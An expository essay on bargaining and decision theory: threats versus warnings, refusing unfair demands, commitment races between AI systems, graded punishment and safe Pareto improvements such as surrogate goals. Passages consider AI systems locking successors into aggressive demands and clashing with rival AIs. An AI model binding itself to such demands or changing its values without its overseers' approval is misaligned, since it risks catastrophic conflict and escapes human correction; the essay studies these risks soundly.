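A responder who refused every unwelcome condition would soon be in trouble, so a refusal policy needs a way to decide which ones to refuse. Parfit (1984) offers one in *Reasons and Persons*. He calls the statement "I will do X unless you do Y" a warning if doing X would be worse for the listener but not for the speaker, and a threat if it would be worse for both.

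A bank that will repossess a house unless the owner keeps up the mortgage is giving a warning, because it would rather have the house than an unpaid loan, whereas the man on Schelling's porch who says he will stab himself unless he gets $10 is making a threat. Ignoring the bank would not deter it, since it would repossess the house even if it had never expected the owner to give in. Samin likewise holds that a landlord who evicts a tenant to let the flat to somebody who pays is not trying to extort anything.

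Bargainers with good alternatives also give warnings. If the car buyer can get an identical car elsewhere for $5,300, "I'll walk away unless you match that price" describes what the buyer would do anyway. The fair division has to reflect that alternative, and a seller who refuses will lose the sale.

Commitment makes threats harder to tell from warnings. Before A signs its contract, A would rather split the $10 evenly than have no deal, so "no deal unless I get $9" is a threat. Once the penalty applies, A prefers no deal to an even split, and by Parfit's definition the same sentence is now a warning. If B judged it by A's new payoffs, A could get round any refusal policy just by signing a contract. B therefore has to use the payoffs A had before A changed them. For the same reason, Samin adds to his rent example the condition that the tenant must be sure the landlord has not altered its own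 preferences to make eviction look attractive.

### The threat-ignorer

Parfit also describes the most uncompromising form of the refusal policy. He imagines people who cannot deceive one another and who never do what they believe will be worse for themselves. One of them could gain a great deal by becoming a threat-fulfiller, someone who always carries out threats, even at a loss. This person could refuse to cooperate without the largest share of the benefits, and the others would give way because holding out would be worse for them. A crueller threat-fulfiller could enslave the others by threatening to destroy everyone.

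Parfit's answer is to become a threat-ignorer, someone who always ignores threats, however bad the consequences. Threat-fulfillers can see that a threat against such a person would fail and that they would hurt themselves by carrying it out, so they don't make one.

In an appendix, Parfit compares the gains from each disposition. A threat-fulfiller does best when nobody else ignores threats, and can end up better off than if everyone had stayed as they were. A threat-ignorer can only avoid a loss, which in the $10 game would mean keeping $5 instead of falling to $1. Threats become less useful as more people learn to ignore them, and there is always a risk of making one by mistake. Once everyone ignores threats, a person may do better to stop being a threat-fulfiller, but should go on ignoring threats in case somebody starts making them again. Parfit concludes that in a world without deception,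 nearly everyone would do well to become a threat-ignorer who also keeps promises.

He adds that ignoring threats can itself be a threat, since someone who ignores threats may be carrying out their own threat to ignore everyone else's. A plan to refuse $4 is such a threat, because refusing leaves both sides worse off. This is one source of the objection that responders have no advantage over self-binders.

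### The bomb and the coconut

Parfit accepts that ignoring threats would be a useful disposition, but he denies that this makes it rational to ignore a particular threat. In his example, two people are on a desert island, and one has a bomb that will go off unless its owner regularly dials a secret number, so killing the owner would not help. The owner becomes a threat-fulfiller and forces the other to work as a slave. The slave then becomes a visible and reliable threat-ignorer, and the slavery ends.

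One day the owner forgets about the change. He wants a coconut that the former slave has just picked, and he repeats the old threat to blow them both up. The threat-ignorer knows what will happen but refuses, and both die. Parfit says it was rational to acquire the disposition but irrational to refuse, since refusing is disastrous for the person who does it and better for no one. He calls this combination "rational irrationality".

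The philosopher David Gauthier disagreed. He held that if a disposition makes one's life go better, acting on it is rational, even when the act considered alone is a loss. At first he accepted that this applied to the coconut case. Parfit (2001) recounts in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality* that Gauthier later held that people need not stick to a disposition once they know it has failed to make their lives go better. MacIntosh (2022) attributes to Gauthier's 1994 article *Assure and Threaten* the similar condition that it is never rational to act on an intention if one expects to end up worse off than if one had never formed it.

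That condition gives refusal less support than it may seem to. Suppose B intended to refuse low offers, but A has irrevocably demanded $9 anyway. If B refuses, B gets nothing. If B had never formed the intention, B would now have $1, so on Gauthier's later view B should take the dollar.

Parfit thinks this revision still does not go far enough. He changes the story so that being a threat-ignorer once saved the person's life, and adds that rescuers have just landed on the beach. The disposition has then done more good than harm overall, so Gauthier's revised principle still requires the person to die over a coconut minutes before being freed. Gauthier could require instead that the disposition be useful at the moment of acting. But that would undermine his account of promises, because trustworthiness is often useful when people make an agreement and a burden when they have to keep it.

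Gauthier also argued from nuclear deterrence that people who accept deterrent policies "cannot consistently reject the actions they require". Parfit replied that the policies do not require the acts, because the protection comes from the intention or disposition. He called the acts that follow "merely the unwelcome side-effects".

### The policy-based reply

Logical decision theorists dispute the separation between disposition and act, because an accurate predictor foresees the act itself. If B would take the dollar when offered it, A foresaw that, and B never had the protection of a refusal policy. B therefore cannot benefit from being someone who refuses while deciding case by case to accept.

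The reply works better for the $9 contract than for the coconut. A decides whether to sign based on what it expects B to do, but the owner of the bomb has forgotten. That threat isn't based on an accurate prediction, so giving up the coconut this time would not have invited it. An updateless agent has to defend the refusal more indirectly, by arguing that the policy was the best one available before anyone knew whether such a lapse would happen, and that ending slavery may have been worth a small chance of dying.

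Yudkowsky's graded rule would also greatly reduce the harm in Parfit's example. The bomb's owner gains a coconut if the threat works and dies if it fails. If the owner's life is worth a million coconuts, a refusal probability just over one in a million makes the threat unprofitable, so the person under threat would almost always hand over the coconut. A demand for a lifetime's labour would require a much higher chance of refusal. The rule doesn't answer Parfit's argument, though, because about once in a million times it still requires someone to die for a coconut.

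Schwarz makes the same objection in *On Functional Decision Theory*, which draws on his referee's report on a paper by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares about a version of logical decision theory. He imagines someone who can keep a ruinous secret from being exposed by paying a blackmailer $1. The blackmailer is very good at predicting who will pay, though not infallible, and the victim knows that nothing like this will happen again. Schwarz thinks refusing would be insane. Someone disposed to refuse would probably not have been blackmailed, but he writes that "Not being blackmailed isn't on the table" once the threat has been made.

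Schwarz also questions the claim that refusers do better. Among people already facing blackmail, those who pay do far better. Refusers look better only if one compares whole lives and counts the times nobody tried to blackmail them. He thinks that comparison is reasonable for an engineer deciding what kind of agent to build, but the best choice would depend on the agent's surroundings, such as whether someone sets out to punish refusers. He concedes that neither side can prove its verdict on the $1 from neutral premises.

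Deterrence may not need a new theory of rationality. Schwarz points out that an agent who follows causal decision theory and has a vengeful streak will also refuse blackmail. If B would get more than a dollar's worth of satisfaction from turning down an insulting offer of $1, refusing is B's best response, and a proposer who knows this will offer more. On this account, Schelling's enraged house seller has preferences that make the buyer's bet a bad idea.

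An experiment supports this account of how people deter one another. *Credible Threats* (2025) tests a model in which anger depends on what a person expected to receive. In one version, one side could send the other a message beforehand. Threats changed what both players expected, led to more punishment at the punisher's own expense, and deterred the other players from exploiting their position. So announced refusals can be credible between people even without a contract or a reputation. But in the model this effect comes from emotion, and the results do not show whether a responder without anger would be right to refuse.

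### Repeated offers and an unfinished theory

The acceptance formula assumes there is only one offer. Suppose A may try again after a refusal, and B judges each offer as if it were the only one. A can start by offering $1, which B accepts about five times in nine, and add a dollar after every refusal. They always reach a deal eventually, and B never gets more than $5. Working backwards from the last offer gives an expected $8.33 for A and $1.67 for B.

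Even if B resolved to accept nothing below $5 after the first refusal, A would still open with $1 and fall back on an even split if that failed, for an expected $7.22. Samin suggests rejecting all opening offers, explaining the policy, and using the random rule only on an offer that the rival cannot follow with a better one. But rivals sometimes have innocent reasons to raise their offers. A buyer may have tried another seller and found the price higher than expected, and a seller who never reconsiders will lose that sale. No one in the discussion of Samin's post found a version that allows for honest second offers without also rewarding staged ones.

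An irrevocably committed A is less of a problem here, because it cannot come back and offer $2. A bluffing A can come back, so B has to make its own refusal final, which takes a commitment of the kind Schelling described. The refusal also has to leave the rival worse off. Yudkowsky warned in a 2013 post that offering to sell fewer goods at a lower price won't deter a buyer who can get the rest on the same terms elsewhere.

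The rule also lacks a formal derivation. Yudkowsky has said that he was describing properties a solution should have, and that he had no way to derive one from first principles. *Cooperative Oracles*, a later forum post, formalises and generalises the 2013 idea. It gives each player a utility function and a "fair set", the outcomes in which that player does not feel exploited. The formal version takes these sets as given, so it does not settle what counts as fair either.

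That omission matters because the same arithmetic can enforce a greedy benchmark. Suppose B regards $9 for itself and $1 for A as fair. B can then accept an even split just under 20% of the time, so A expects slightly less than $1 from proposing one. If A foresees this and maximizes its expected payoff, it will offer B $9.

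## The view that neither side has the advantage

A responder who turns down most even splits because it thinks it deserves $9 is making an inflexible demand. So is a responder who enforces a benchmark of $5, though it demands less. It has fixed its answers in advance and expects the proposer to adapt, just as A expects B to adapt to its contract. On the third view, demanding and refusing are the same move made by opposite parties, so anticipating the move doesn't determine who yields.

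Suppose A can either insist on $9 or ask for an even split, and B can either follow Yudkowsky's acceptance rule or accept anything. The table gives their average earnings in dollars, with A's first.

| | B follows the acceptance rule | B accepts anything |
|---|---|---|
| **A insists on $9** | 4.92, 0.55 | 9, 1 |
| **A asks for $5** | 5, 5 | 5, 5 |

If A is certain to insist, B does better to accept anything, because $1 is more than 55 cents. If B is certain to follow the rule, A does better to ask for $5. So the top right and bottom left cells are both equilibria. Schelling expects the top right and Yudkowsky the bottom left. If each side counts on the other to adapt, the result is the top left cell, where each earns less than it would have by adapting.

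### Commitment races

In *The Commitment Races problem*, Kokotajlo considers agents that choose entirely by expected consequences and don't care how their present options came about. He calls them bullies because they threaten anyone they expect to give in without retaliating, and cowards because they give in to credible threats unless they worry enough about their reputation. When little is at stake, that worry is usually enough to make them refuse, since giving in would invite more threats. But when a single encounter matters enough, whichever agent commits first can take nearly everything, so each wants to commit as soon as possible.

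In Kokotajlo's sense, who moves first depends on what each side knows about the other's commitment when it chooses, not on clock time. Suppose B works out on Monday that A will bind itself to $9 on Friday, and B decides to accept $1. On Friday, A signs its contract without having thought about B. A has still moved first, because B knew about A's commitment when it chose, while A knew nothing of B's.

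Knowing more can therefore be a handicap. One commenter argued that the race is about knowledge and that the better predictor should win. Kokotajlo answered that an ignorant agent can commit blindly and still win if its rival knows enough to foresee the commitment and is cowardly enough to go along with it. Soto adds that an agent can learn too much without observing anything, because thinking through the game's incentives gives it some idea of what its rival will do. An agent that wants to keep its bargaining power may then commit before thinking further. Abram Demski, who has worked with Soto on updateless theories, calls this "a race to make the most uninformed decision."

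All the agents would do better if everyone thought for longer, but each gains by stopping to commit a little earlier than the others. If two commit at about the same time, their commitments may clash. DiGiovanni, in *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (2026), gives the example of two AI systems that can each lock a successor into demanding 60% of a contested resource. If each needs time to verify what the other has done, both may lock in the demand before either finds out.

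DiGiovanni argues that an AI demanding 60% may not dare to make an exception for cases where it discovers an incompatible commitment. The exception might help it avoid conflict, but a rival who saw it could make a high demand and wait for the AI to back down. Kokotajlo raises the related problem that thinking of the right exceptions takes time, and meanwhile an agent may realise that some rival will threaten it whatever it does. If the agent is a coward, it will then add an exception for that rival.

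### Two fair ways to cut a pie

Two agents can also clash when neither is trying to exploit the other. Kokotajlo imagines two AI systems that each resolve to resist bullies and punish them heavily. One counts any demand above the Nash bargaining solution as bullying, while the other uses the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution as its threshold. When they meet years later, they end up in all-out war.

Both solutions are standard definitions of a reasonable bargain. The Nash solution is the deal that maximises the product of the two sides' gains over having no deal. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives each side the same fraction of the most it could have got, and makes that fraction as large as possible. If two people value money the same way, both solutions split $10 evenly, but they can differ when one side has more to gain.

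A and B are bargaining over a pie with 12 slices. A could eat all 12, but B is full after 6. Each places equal value on every slice it eats and no value on leftovers.

| Slices for A and B | Product of gains | Fraction of A's maximum | Fraction of B's maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 and 6 | 36 | 1/2 | 1 |
| 8 and 4 | 32 | 2/3 | 2/3 |

The Nash solution gives A and B six slices each, and the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives A eight and B four. If A has bound itself to take no less than eight and B no less than six, their demands total 14 slices, but there are only 12. They get nothing, even though each has asked only for its share under a respectable theory.

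The acceptance rule would reduce the loss from an honest disagreement but not eliminate it. If A proposes eight slices for A and four for B, B agrees with a probability just under 6/8, so A averages almost six slices and B almost three. If B proposes six each, A agrees with a probability just under 4/6, because A thinks B should have only four, and each averages almost four slices. On average, they lose about a quarter of the pie when A proposes and about a third when B does.

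Another commenter suggested that agents commit only to a procedure. When they meet, they would agree on a description of their situation and then apply a recognised solution to it. This would let them keep learning until they meet, but they would still have to bargain over which solution to apply.

### Which side should adapt

Yudkowsky thinks commitment races happen only between agents who "act like idiots" when they meet somebody who seems committed. He would apply his acceptance rule no matter how early the other side had bound itself. He distrusts any theory in which whoever moves first gets $9, especially if that is the agent with less computing power. He invented an early logical decision theory because he similarly doubted that two perfectly rational agents who understood each other would have to defect in a prisoner's dilemma.

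DiGiovanni doubts that the prisoner's dilemma is a good guide. Both players prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection, and the game's symmetry makes cooperation an obvious goal. In a bargain, many deals are better for both sides than no deal, and the sides disagree about which to choose. The agents in a commitment race also have to choose their policies before they understand each other.

Soto argues that a self-binder can use the refusal policy against the responder. A can inspect B's benchmark and punish B for holding the wrong one, using the same arithmetic that lets a greedy responder enforce a benchmark of $9. If A always makes a deal with a B that asks for $1, but makes a deal less than 20% of the time with a B that holds out for $5, B's best response is to ask for $1.

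Each policy therefore works only against an opponent that adapts to it. B has a reason to enforce its own standard if it thinks A is predicting B's behavior and responding to it, and a reason to give way if it thinks A has already taken that enforcement into account. DiGiovanni makes a similar point about would-be exploiters, who can reason that compromise would weaken their bargaining power and so commit not to be fair. Such an agent may later end up in a conflict that leaves it worse off, but it made the commitment because it expected to gain. Kokotajlo agrees that people have the same incentive to commit first whether they want to exploit others or prevent exploitation.

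Yudkowsky expects capable agents to play in a way that gives neither side a reason to try to out-think the other. He denies that they would play a game in which each picks a level of sophistication and whoever picks the higher level takes $9. If an opponent insisted on such a contest, he would refuse every offer below $9, whatever level the opponent picked.

Soto accepts that a superintelligent agent could do this, but asks why most would. The idea that nobody should profit from being more sophisticated is itself a standard of fairness, and agents could disagree about it as they do about dollars. If a new AI believes that most others are simulating it and best-responding, it has good reason to be stubborn. Soto also points out that the refuser loses its dollar, and may have missed the chance to be aggressive towards an agent that would have yielded.

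Wei Dai, who proposed updateless decision theory, doesn't know how to turn Yudkowsky's account of what he would do in one game into a decision theory, even informally. Dai has worked on the problem on and off since 2009, and says that he and everyone else who tried have got stuck in roughly the same place. He finds it plausible that the best answer is for everyone to try to win these races as cleverly as they can, or some messy mixture of racing and trading. Yudkowsky agreed that there is a structural problem he cannot resolve.

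The objection shows that refusal has no logical advantage, but a fair demand may still be safer in practice. Two agents can make a deal if each asks for $5 but not if each asks for $9. DiGiovanni accepts that more kinds of agents will agree to fair demands and that evolution tends to favour a preference for symmetric ones. He expects capable agents to mostly avoid catastrophic conflict, but he thinks some agents may have unusual values or little to lose and may find the risk of conflict worth taking.

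### Beliefs formed before the meeting

An updateless agent can wait until bargaining begins, work out what it would have wanted to commit to beforehand, and do that, so it may not need to hurry. But what it would have wanted depends on what it believed before it learned about its rival, and two agents may have started with different beliefs.

In the $10 game, when A insists on $9, it loses only eight cents against a B that follows the acceptance rule and gains $4 against a B that accepts anything. A therefore gains on average by insisting if more than about one responder in 50 accepts anything. B gains on average by following the acceptance rule if about one proposer in ten foresees it. Suppose A thinks that one responder in 20 accepts anything, and B thinks that one proposer in five foresees the rule. Both estimates could be accurate, in which case A's best policy is to insist and B's is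 to follow the rule. When they meet, A averages $4.92 and B averages 55 cents.

The same thing happens in Chicken. DiGiovanni observes that if two updateless agents both avoid reacting to each other's demands, they are back to choosing simultaneously. Driving on is worthwhile only if the chance that the other driver also drives on is below the limit worked out earlier, just under 5%. Two drivers who both start by assuming a 3% chance will therefore drive on and crash, while two who start by assuming 10% will both swerve.

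A driver could avoid the crash by waiting to see what the other does, but a rival who foresaw this would drive on. Soto regards this as a basic trade-off. An agent that lets its action depend on its rival's can choose the best response, but the rival can then influence what it does. An updateless agent still faces the trade-off, because its earlier self has to decide which information should affect its later actions. Soto knows of no rule for making that decision that works whatever the agent believes.

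One suggestion is that an agent should stay updateless about what it observes but take account of anything it works out for itself, so that it would never have a reason to stop thinking. Soto replied that this works well if everybody does it, but some agents might still start with beliefs that made exploiting others' reasoning look advantageous, and commit to doing so before they had thought much about it.

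*Open-minded updatelessness* (2023) deals with agents that commit before they have thought of some relevant possibility. When such an agent becomes aware of the possibility, it revises its original beliefs to include it and reconsiders the commitment on that basis. If B insisted on six slices of pie only because it had never heard of the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, it could now reconsider its demand. DiGiovanni accepts that this would prevent that kind of mistake. It would not help if B had known about both solutions when it committed and had expected A to give way.

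Greater intelligence may not help either. Soto gives the example of the board game Go, where a player who improves finds it easier to beat a human but no easier to beat a copy of themselves. Better reasoners will find better ways both to coordinate and to get a little more for themselves, and it's an open question which will improve faster.

Kokotajlo is more hopeful, though he still treats the problem as a priority. An agent that understands commitment races has a reason to stop being a pure best responder, and he expects most agents to start out with some learned or inherited defences against exploitation. The more such agents there are, the less an agent gains by binding itself to an aggressive demand.

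### Delaying the commitment

One forum proposal would have agents register their commitments with a shared body, such as a blockchain network or a powerful international institution. The registry would record when each commitment arrived and treat it as tentative for a fixed period. Before the period ended, each party would submit a sealed decision to keep or cancel its commitment. The party that registered second could make its decision depend on the first party's, but not the other way round.

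Suppose Alice and Bob are playing Chicken for slightly different payoffs. A crash costs each of them 100. If only one swerves, that driver loses 20 and the other gains 10. Alice registers a commitment to drive on, and a second later Bob does the same without having seen hers. With ordinary commitments they would crash, but here Bob can submit a sealed decision to cancel his if Alice keeps hers. When they open the decisions, Alice's commitment stands and Bob's is cancelled, so he swerves.

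A further rule would let Alice make her decision depend on a new offer from Bob. He could propose that they both stop, and that he publicly admit she is the braver driver and pay her 1. Alice would get 11 instead of 10, and Bob would lose 1 instead of 20.

This would work well for DiGiovanni's two AI systems, which clash only because neither learns of the other's demand in time. It is less useful for deciding who should yield. Whoever registers first gets the better outcome, so there is still a race, though only at the start. If B refuses on principle to reward a demand for $9, an earlier time stamp on A's demand gives B no obvious reason to give in. Bob could also insist on driving on, in the hope that Alice would lose her nerve or to build a reputation for ruthlessness.

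The proposal also depends on everyone using the registry. Agents could bind themselves by other means, or hire a trusted intermediary to announce their sealed decision in advance and then submit it. The proposal describes adoption as the hardest part, because committing through the registry would have to be easier or more convincing for agents than committing outside it.

### Destroying part of the pie

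If agents can't avoid incompatible demands, they might still reduce the losses from a small clash. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) proposes a graded punishment for artificial superintelligences that commit to a share of a pie before seeing each other's demands. Each side destroys whatever the other takes beyond the share it was willing to leave. It then destroys another half a percentage point for each point by which its own share falls short of its demand.

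Suppose both demand 51%. Each is willing to leave the other 49%. If each ends up with *x*, then

*x* = 49 − ½(51 − *x*),

which gives *x* = 47. So they lose 6% of the pie between them. But the loss grows quickly, because they destroy three percentage points for every point by which their demands exceed the whole.

| Each side demands | Each side ends up with | Share of the pie destroyed |
|---|---|---|
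| 51% | 47% | 6% |
| 55% | 35% | 30% |
| 60% | 20% | 60% |
| 66.7% | 0% | 100% |

The extra half-point is meant to deter greedy guesses. Suppose B demands 51% and only trims A's share to 49%. A can then demand 70% at no risk, because it would get all 70% if B wanted only 30%, and it still gets 49% otherwise. With the extra punishment, A ends up with 28%, 21 points less than if it had asked for 49%. Asking for 70% can gain A at most 21 points against a rival who wants 30%, so A would need to expect such a rival at least half the time. But the punishment also cuts B's own share from 51% to 9%.

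The remedy works less well when honest agents disagree by more than a little. In the 12-slice example, where A demands eight slices and B demands six, A would get four and B would get two. That is better than nothing, but if A made the offer and B followed the acceptance rule, A would average almost six slices and B almost three. The punishment also works only if each side can destroy part of the other's share, which two drivers heading for a collision cannot do.

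The post originally put the chance that this solution works at 75%. It argued that no real deadline forces an intelligent agent to commit hastily, because the agent can refuse to simulate its rival until it is ready. Three days later, the post added a potentially fatal objection. An agent might make an exception for a rival that bound itself to an inflexible demand before it could have known about the exception. Yielding to such a rival would not encourage others, since the rival could not have been expecting a concession. But it would mean that an agent could still win by binding itself in ignorance. The revised post claims only that, if two commitments overlap slightly, graded punishment can keep the clash from becoming a disaster.

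### Safe Pareto improvements

The third remedy is to make clashes between demands less harmful without changing the demands themselves, through a safe Pareto improvement. This is a change the parties agree to that leaves each of them at least as well off as before, whatever bargaining strategies they were going to use. Safe Pareto improvements are the subject of DiGiovanni's 2026 agenda for the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research organisation concerned with worst-case outcomes from advanced AI.

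Suppose two agents are negotiating over the values of an AI that will succeed them. One demands a 50% share, and the other demands 80% and will set off a doomsday device if it doesn't get it. DiGiovanni suggests that each keep its demand but add a clause that applies when the other agent has the same clause. Under this clause, if they fail to agree, both will try to take over without using doomsday devices. They could go further and simulate a war, then honour the result. The agenda cites single combat as a possible historical precedent.

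Another version uses what DiGiovanni calls a surrogate goal. An agent gives its successor an additional aim, so that a blackmailer can threaten this aim instead of something the agent originally cared about. The successor must be as likely to give in to the new threat as to the old one, and the new threat must be slightly easier to carry out, so that the blackmailer prefers it. If the successor refuses and the blackmailer carries out the threat, this does not harm the agent's original aims.

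Neither version requires the parties to agree on what is fair, so this remedy avoids the dispute between the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions. But people may take more risks when a clash does less harm. In Chicken, if an agreement reduced the loss from a crash from 100 to 10, driving on would be the better choice whenever the chance of the other driver doing the same was below about 36%, up from just under 5%. Drivers who responded to this would crash more often, which could cancel the benefit.

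DiGiovanni therefore considers two conditions on each side's demands. The first is that an agent demand as much as it would have if its counterpart had stayed out of the agreement. The second is that it demand as much as it would have if it had known beforehand that the counterpart would stay out. An agent could meet the first condition and fail the second. For example, it might ask for 60% whether or not its counterpart takes part, but have asked for only 50% if it had known from the start that the counterpart would stay out. Researchers haven't settled whether both conditions are necessary.

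The parties may also fail to adopt the same improvement. Some may stay out and bargain harder against those willing to take part, while others may insist on incompatible versions, which would bring back the original bargaining problem. DiGiovanni says that a 2024 paper on which he was lead author gives conditions under which each agent would choose to use the same improvement. This improvement leaves no agent worse off than if it had conceded completely. In the pie example, A would get at least the six slices that B was willing to leave it, and B would get at least four.

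Those numbers resemble the result of the 2013 suggestion that each side receive what the other considers fair for it, and the same weakness can appear here. If A can always count on its six slices, it risks little by demanding 11 instead of eight, while B's guarantee falls from four slices to one. DiGiovanni acknowledges that one algorithm in the 2024 paper encourages this kind of exploitation and needs revision. The natural fix is to withhold the guarantee from anyone who bargains harder because of it. But A then has to verify what B would have demanded in other circumstances, which is much harder than checking what B demands now. The results also assume that the agents commit independently, so they do not yet fully cover a race in which one side can influence the other by committing first.

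In its agenda, the Center on Long-Term Risk expects advanced AI systems to use safe Pareto improvements by default, but worries that the systems or their developers may rule these improvements out by accident. For instance, a developer might sensibly forbid an AI to change its values without human approval. If a war then killed all humans, the AI could never adopt a surrogate goal. The Center plans to test whether current AI models recommend commitments that would rule out safe Pareto improvements, and to study when agents would have reason to agree to such improvements. Its *Research* page already lists plans for a 2027 agenda.

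Timing may be a problem for surrogate goals too, since DiGiovanni notes that they arguably work only if an agent adopts them before making any other bargaining commitments. An agent that has already fixed its demands has less reason to keep them moderate once threats can no longer hurt anything it originally cared about, and a rival who realises this may refuse to take part.

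## Whether it matters how an inflexible demand came about

A best responder concedes to a demand for $9 however the demand came about. An agent that refuses demands in order to discourage them has to ask whether refusals could have deterred anyone from creating this one. Refusal would have no such effect in Yudkowsky's example of a field with an unfair yield of grain, because the field would be the same next year whatever the farmer did.

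An inflexible demand is natural if nobody created it to influence the responder. It is made if some agent created it expecting responders to concede. Suppose the responder can always tell natural demands from made ones. The table gives the responder's average earnings under three policies, both against a natural demand for $9 and against a flexible rival who foresees the policy and can either bind itself to $9 or ask for an even split.

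| Responder's policy | Natural demand for $9 | Flexible rival who foresees the policy |
|---|---|---|
| Concede to every demand | $1 | $1 |
| Apply the acceptance rule to every demand | $0.55 | $5 |
| Concede to natural demands, apply the rule to made ones | $1 | $5 |

The policy in the last row does at least as well as the others in both columns. A player who follows it accepts the dollar when the rival's demand is natural, since refusing could not have improved that demand, and still gives the flexible rival no reason to bind itself. Refusing natural demands too would lose only 45 cents each time here, but the loss can be much larger when the alternative to conceding is a crash.

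Yudkowsky asks whether somebody designed the robot, even if the robot itself understands very little. If a responder conceded to every robot too simple to reason about the responder, other agents would have a reason to become or build such robots. Suppose it conceded to any robot whose entire program was to refuse less than $9. A flexible agent who expected $5 from bargaining could then gain $4 by rewriting itself as that program, or by building such a robot and sending it instead.

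Samin also counts a demand as a threat if its holder became inflexible because it expected some agents to give way, even if it knew nothing about the particular responder it would face. Without this rule, an agent could bind itself and avoid refusal just by deliberately not thinking about whom it would meet.

### The proof that no agent always wins

*LDT (and everything else) can be irrational* uses a natural demand to argue that no agent, including one that follows logical decision theory (LDT), is rational in every situation. The post counts one agent as more rational than another in a given problem if it would win more in the same position. The problems it uses are rounds of the $10 demand game.

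We can consider how any agent X plays against a rock with "$9" painted on it, which amounts to a demand for $9 every time.

Suppose X always asks for $1 against this $9 rock. The rock then earns $9 against X. A copy of X earns at most $5 on average against X, because the two copies have the same prospects and at most $10 to share. The rock therefore does better than X at playing against X.

Suppose instead that X sometimes asks for more than $1 against the $9 rock. Whenever it does, the two demands total more than $10 and both players get nothing, so X averages less than $1. A rock with "$1" painted on it would get $1 every time, so it does better than X against the $9 rock.

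Every agent does worse than a rock at something, because it either always asks for $1 against the $9 rock or sometimes asks for more. A best responder always asks for $1, so it loses to the $9 rock in the comparison. An agent that applied the acceptance rule to every demand would average 55 cents against the $9 rock, while the $1 rock gets a dollar.

Neither rock does well in general. The $9 rock gets nothing against another $9 rock, as one commenter pointed out, and the $1 rock never gets more than $1. The proof shows that no decision theory earns the most in every game, but it leaves open which agent would do best over the games an agent is likely to play.

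Some commenters thought the result was obvious, because if an environment can predict what a decision procedure will do, somebody can design the environment to punish that behaviour. The post's author replied that people had expected logical decision theory to be an exception. An agent following it was supposed to have no reason to regret its theory, because it could imitate whatever agent the environment favoured, even a rock if rocks did well.

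Imitating a rock doesn't work here, because the opponent can see who is doing it. Let X be the responder from the last row of the table, and let A be a flexible agent that has just read the proof. A natural rock gets $9 from X. If A resolves to ask for $9, X treats this as a made demand and A averages $4.92. A gets the same average if it builds a robot to ask for $9, or rewrites its own program until only the demand for $9 is left. A would have got $5 by asking for an even split.

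The post concludes that only "a truly natural $9 rock" can win, and that a logical decision theorist playing against another would regret not having been such a rock all along. But nobody can act on that regret, because a rock that someone deliberately made isn't natural. One commenter applied this to AI, saying that if its builders made it a $9 rock because they had noticed how well rocks do, it would get slightly less than $5. The proof therefore doesn't help Schelling's self-binder against a responder who knows where the demand came from.

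### Is the game a fair test?

Critics of the proof object that playing against X is not a fair problem. In a fair problem, an agent's payoff depends on what it does or would do, but not on the procedure that leads it to do so. The natural rock and A's robot behave identically, yet X gives one of them $9 and the other an average of $4.92. A commenter compared this with a game that pays nothing to anyone who has ever used logical decision theory and $100 to everyone else. Users of the theory are bound to lose that game, which is hardly evidence that they reason badly.

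The author answered that meeting an agent of one's own kind is an ordinary problem, since anyone who recommends a decision theory should expect its followers to meet. If playing against a logical decision theorist is unfair, the author suggested, then perhaps logical decision theorists are not fair agents. The author also objected to calling the theory best while leaving such encounters out of the comparison.

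The author also offered a version of the proof that lets the critics choose the standard. Take whatever class of problems they regard as fair, and admit an agent only if playing against it belongs to that class. The argument applies again to the admitted agents. Suppose the standard excludes responders who look into a demand's origin. An admitted agent must still either always yield to a $9 rock or sometimes hold out. If it always yields, the rock beats it in the same way as before, and now a self-binder can collect the $9 too. If it holds out, the $1 rock beats it. (The $9 rock itself should qualify, since it treats every opponent alike.)

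The fairness objection is a good defence of A, which loses to the rock only because of its history. It is less useful to someone who wants to recommend being X. X deters self-binders if it considers how a demand came about, but then playing against it is unfair by the critics' own standard. Playing against X is fair if it ignores how demands came about, but then it either invites self-binders or turns down money from fields.

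Games outside the fair class are not especially strange either. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute have studied a prisoner's dilemma in which programs can read each other's source code. One of these programs, FairBot, cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate and defects otherwise. FairBot can therefore defect against an opponent that would have cooperated, because the opponent's code is too hard to analyse. Most people would still consider FairBot a sensible program and playing against it a reasonable problem.

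Another objection is that a rock has no preferences, so it gains nothing from $9. One commenter denied that anything can be more or less rational than an object that wants nothing. If somebody painted the number on the rock and put it in the responder's way, that person is the real opponent, and the game began when they started painting. So the rock either gains nothing or carries a demand that a person created, which the responder has reason to resist.

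This works for rocks but not for every inflexible bargainer. In the earlier example, a union's members would strike over anything less than $2 an hour. Their demand is made if union officials roused them to frighten management, and natural if they were furious all along. Members who were furious all along certainly care about the extra 40 cents. If management gives in to natural demands but not made ones, they get it, while a calmer union that tried to copy them would not. The proof works as well with people like these as with a painted rock.

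The same commenter compared the $9 rock to a winning lottery ticket, which does not become the rational ticket to buy just because it wins. The author replied that the players in this game know the rules and whom they are facing, whereas someone buying a ticket doesn't know the winning number. But the comparison does fit a natural $9 rock, because being one is a matter of luck, and nobody can choose it after learning what it is worth.

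The post still calls logical decision theory the best one in some sense, and suggests defining rationality as following it instead of as winning. The critics would rather keep defining rationality as winning and restrict which games count. Both sides agree about what happens when A binds itself against X.

### Boulders, envoys and upbringing

Outside a game with labelled rocks, a responder has to decide which demands count as natural. Samin advises refusing whenever the other side's payoffs are unknown. A commenter asked how this would apply to a driver who sees a boulder rolling towards the car, or meets an animal too stupid to predict what drivers do, since the driver should surely swerve in either case.

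Samin agreed. His advice was about players in a game, and his test for a boulder is whether giving way to it causes more boulders to come. A boulder loosened by rain would have come loose however drivers behave. The same is true of an animal that runs into the road without any idea of what drivers will do. In both cases, giving way takes the driver a little time and doesn't cause more boulders or animals to come.

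Now suppose a bandit rolled the boulder onto the road to force cars off it. The bandit created this demand deliberately, but the driver should probably still swerve, because the bandit loses nothing when a car hits the boulder. If the bandit gains 5 when the driver swerves and nothing otherwise, any chance of swerving makes the boulder worth rolling. Drivers would have to hit it every time to remove that incentive, and even then the bandit would only be indifferent. A responder who learns that somebody created a demand deliberately therefore also needs to know how refusing would affect that person.

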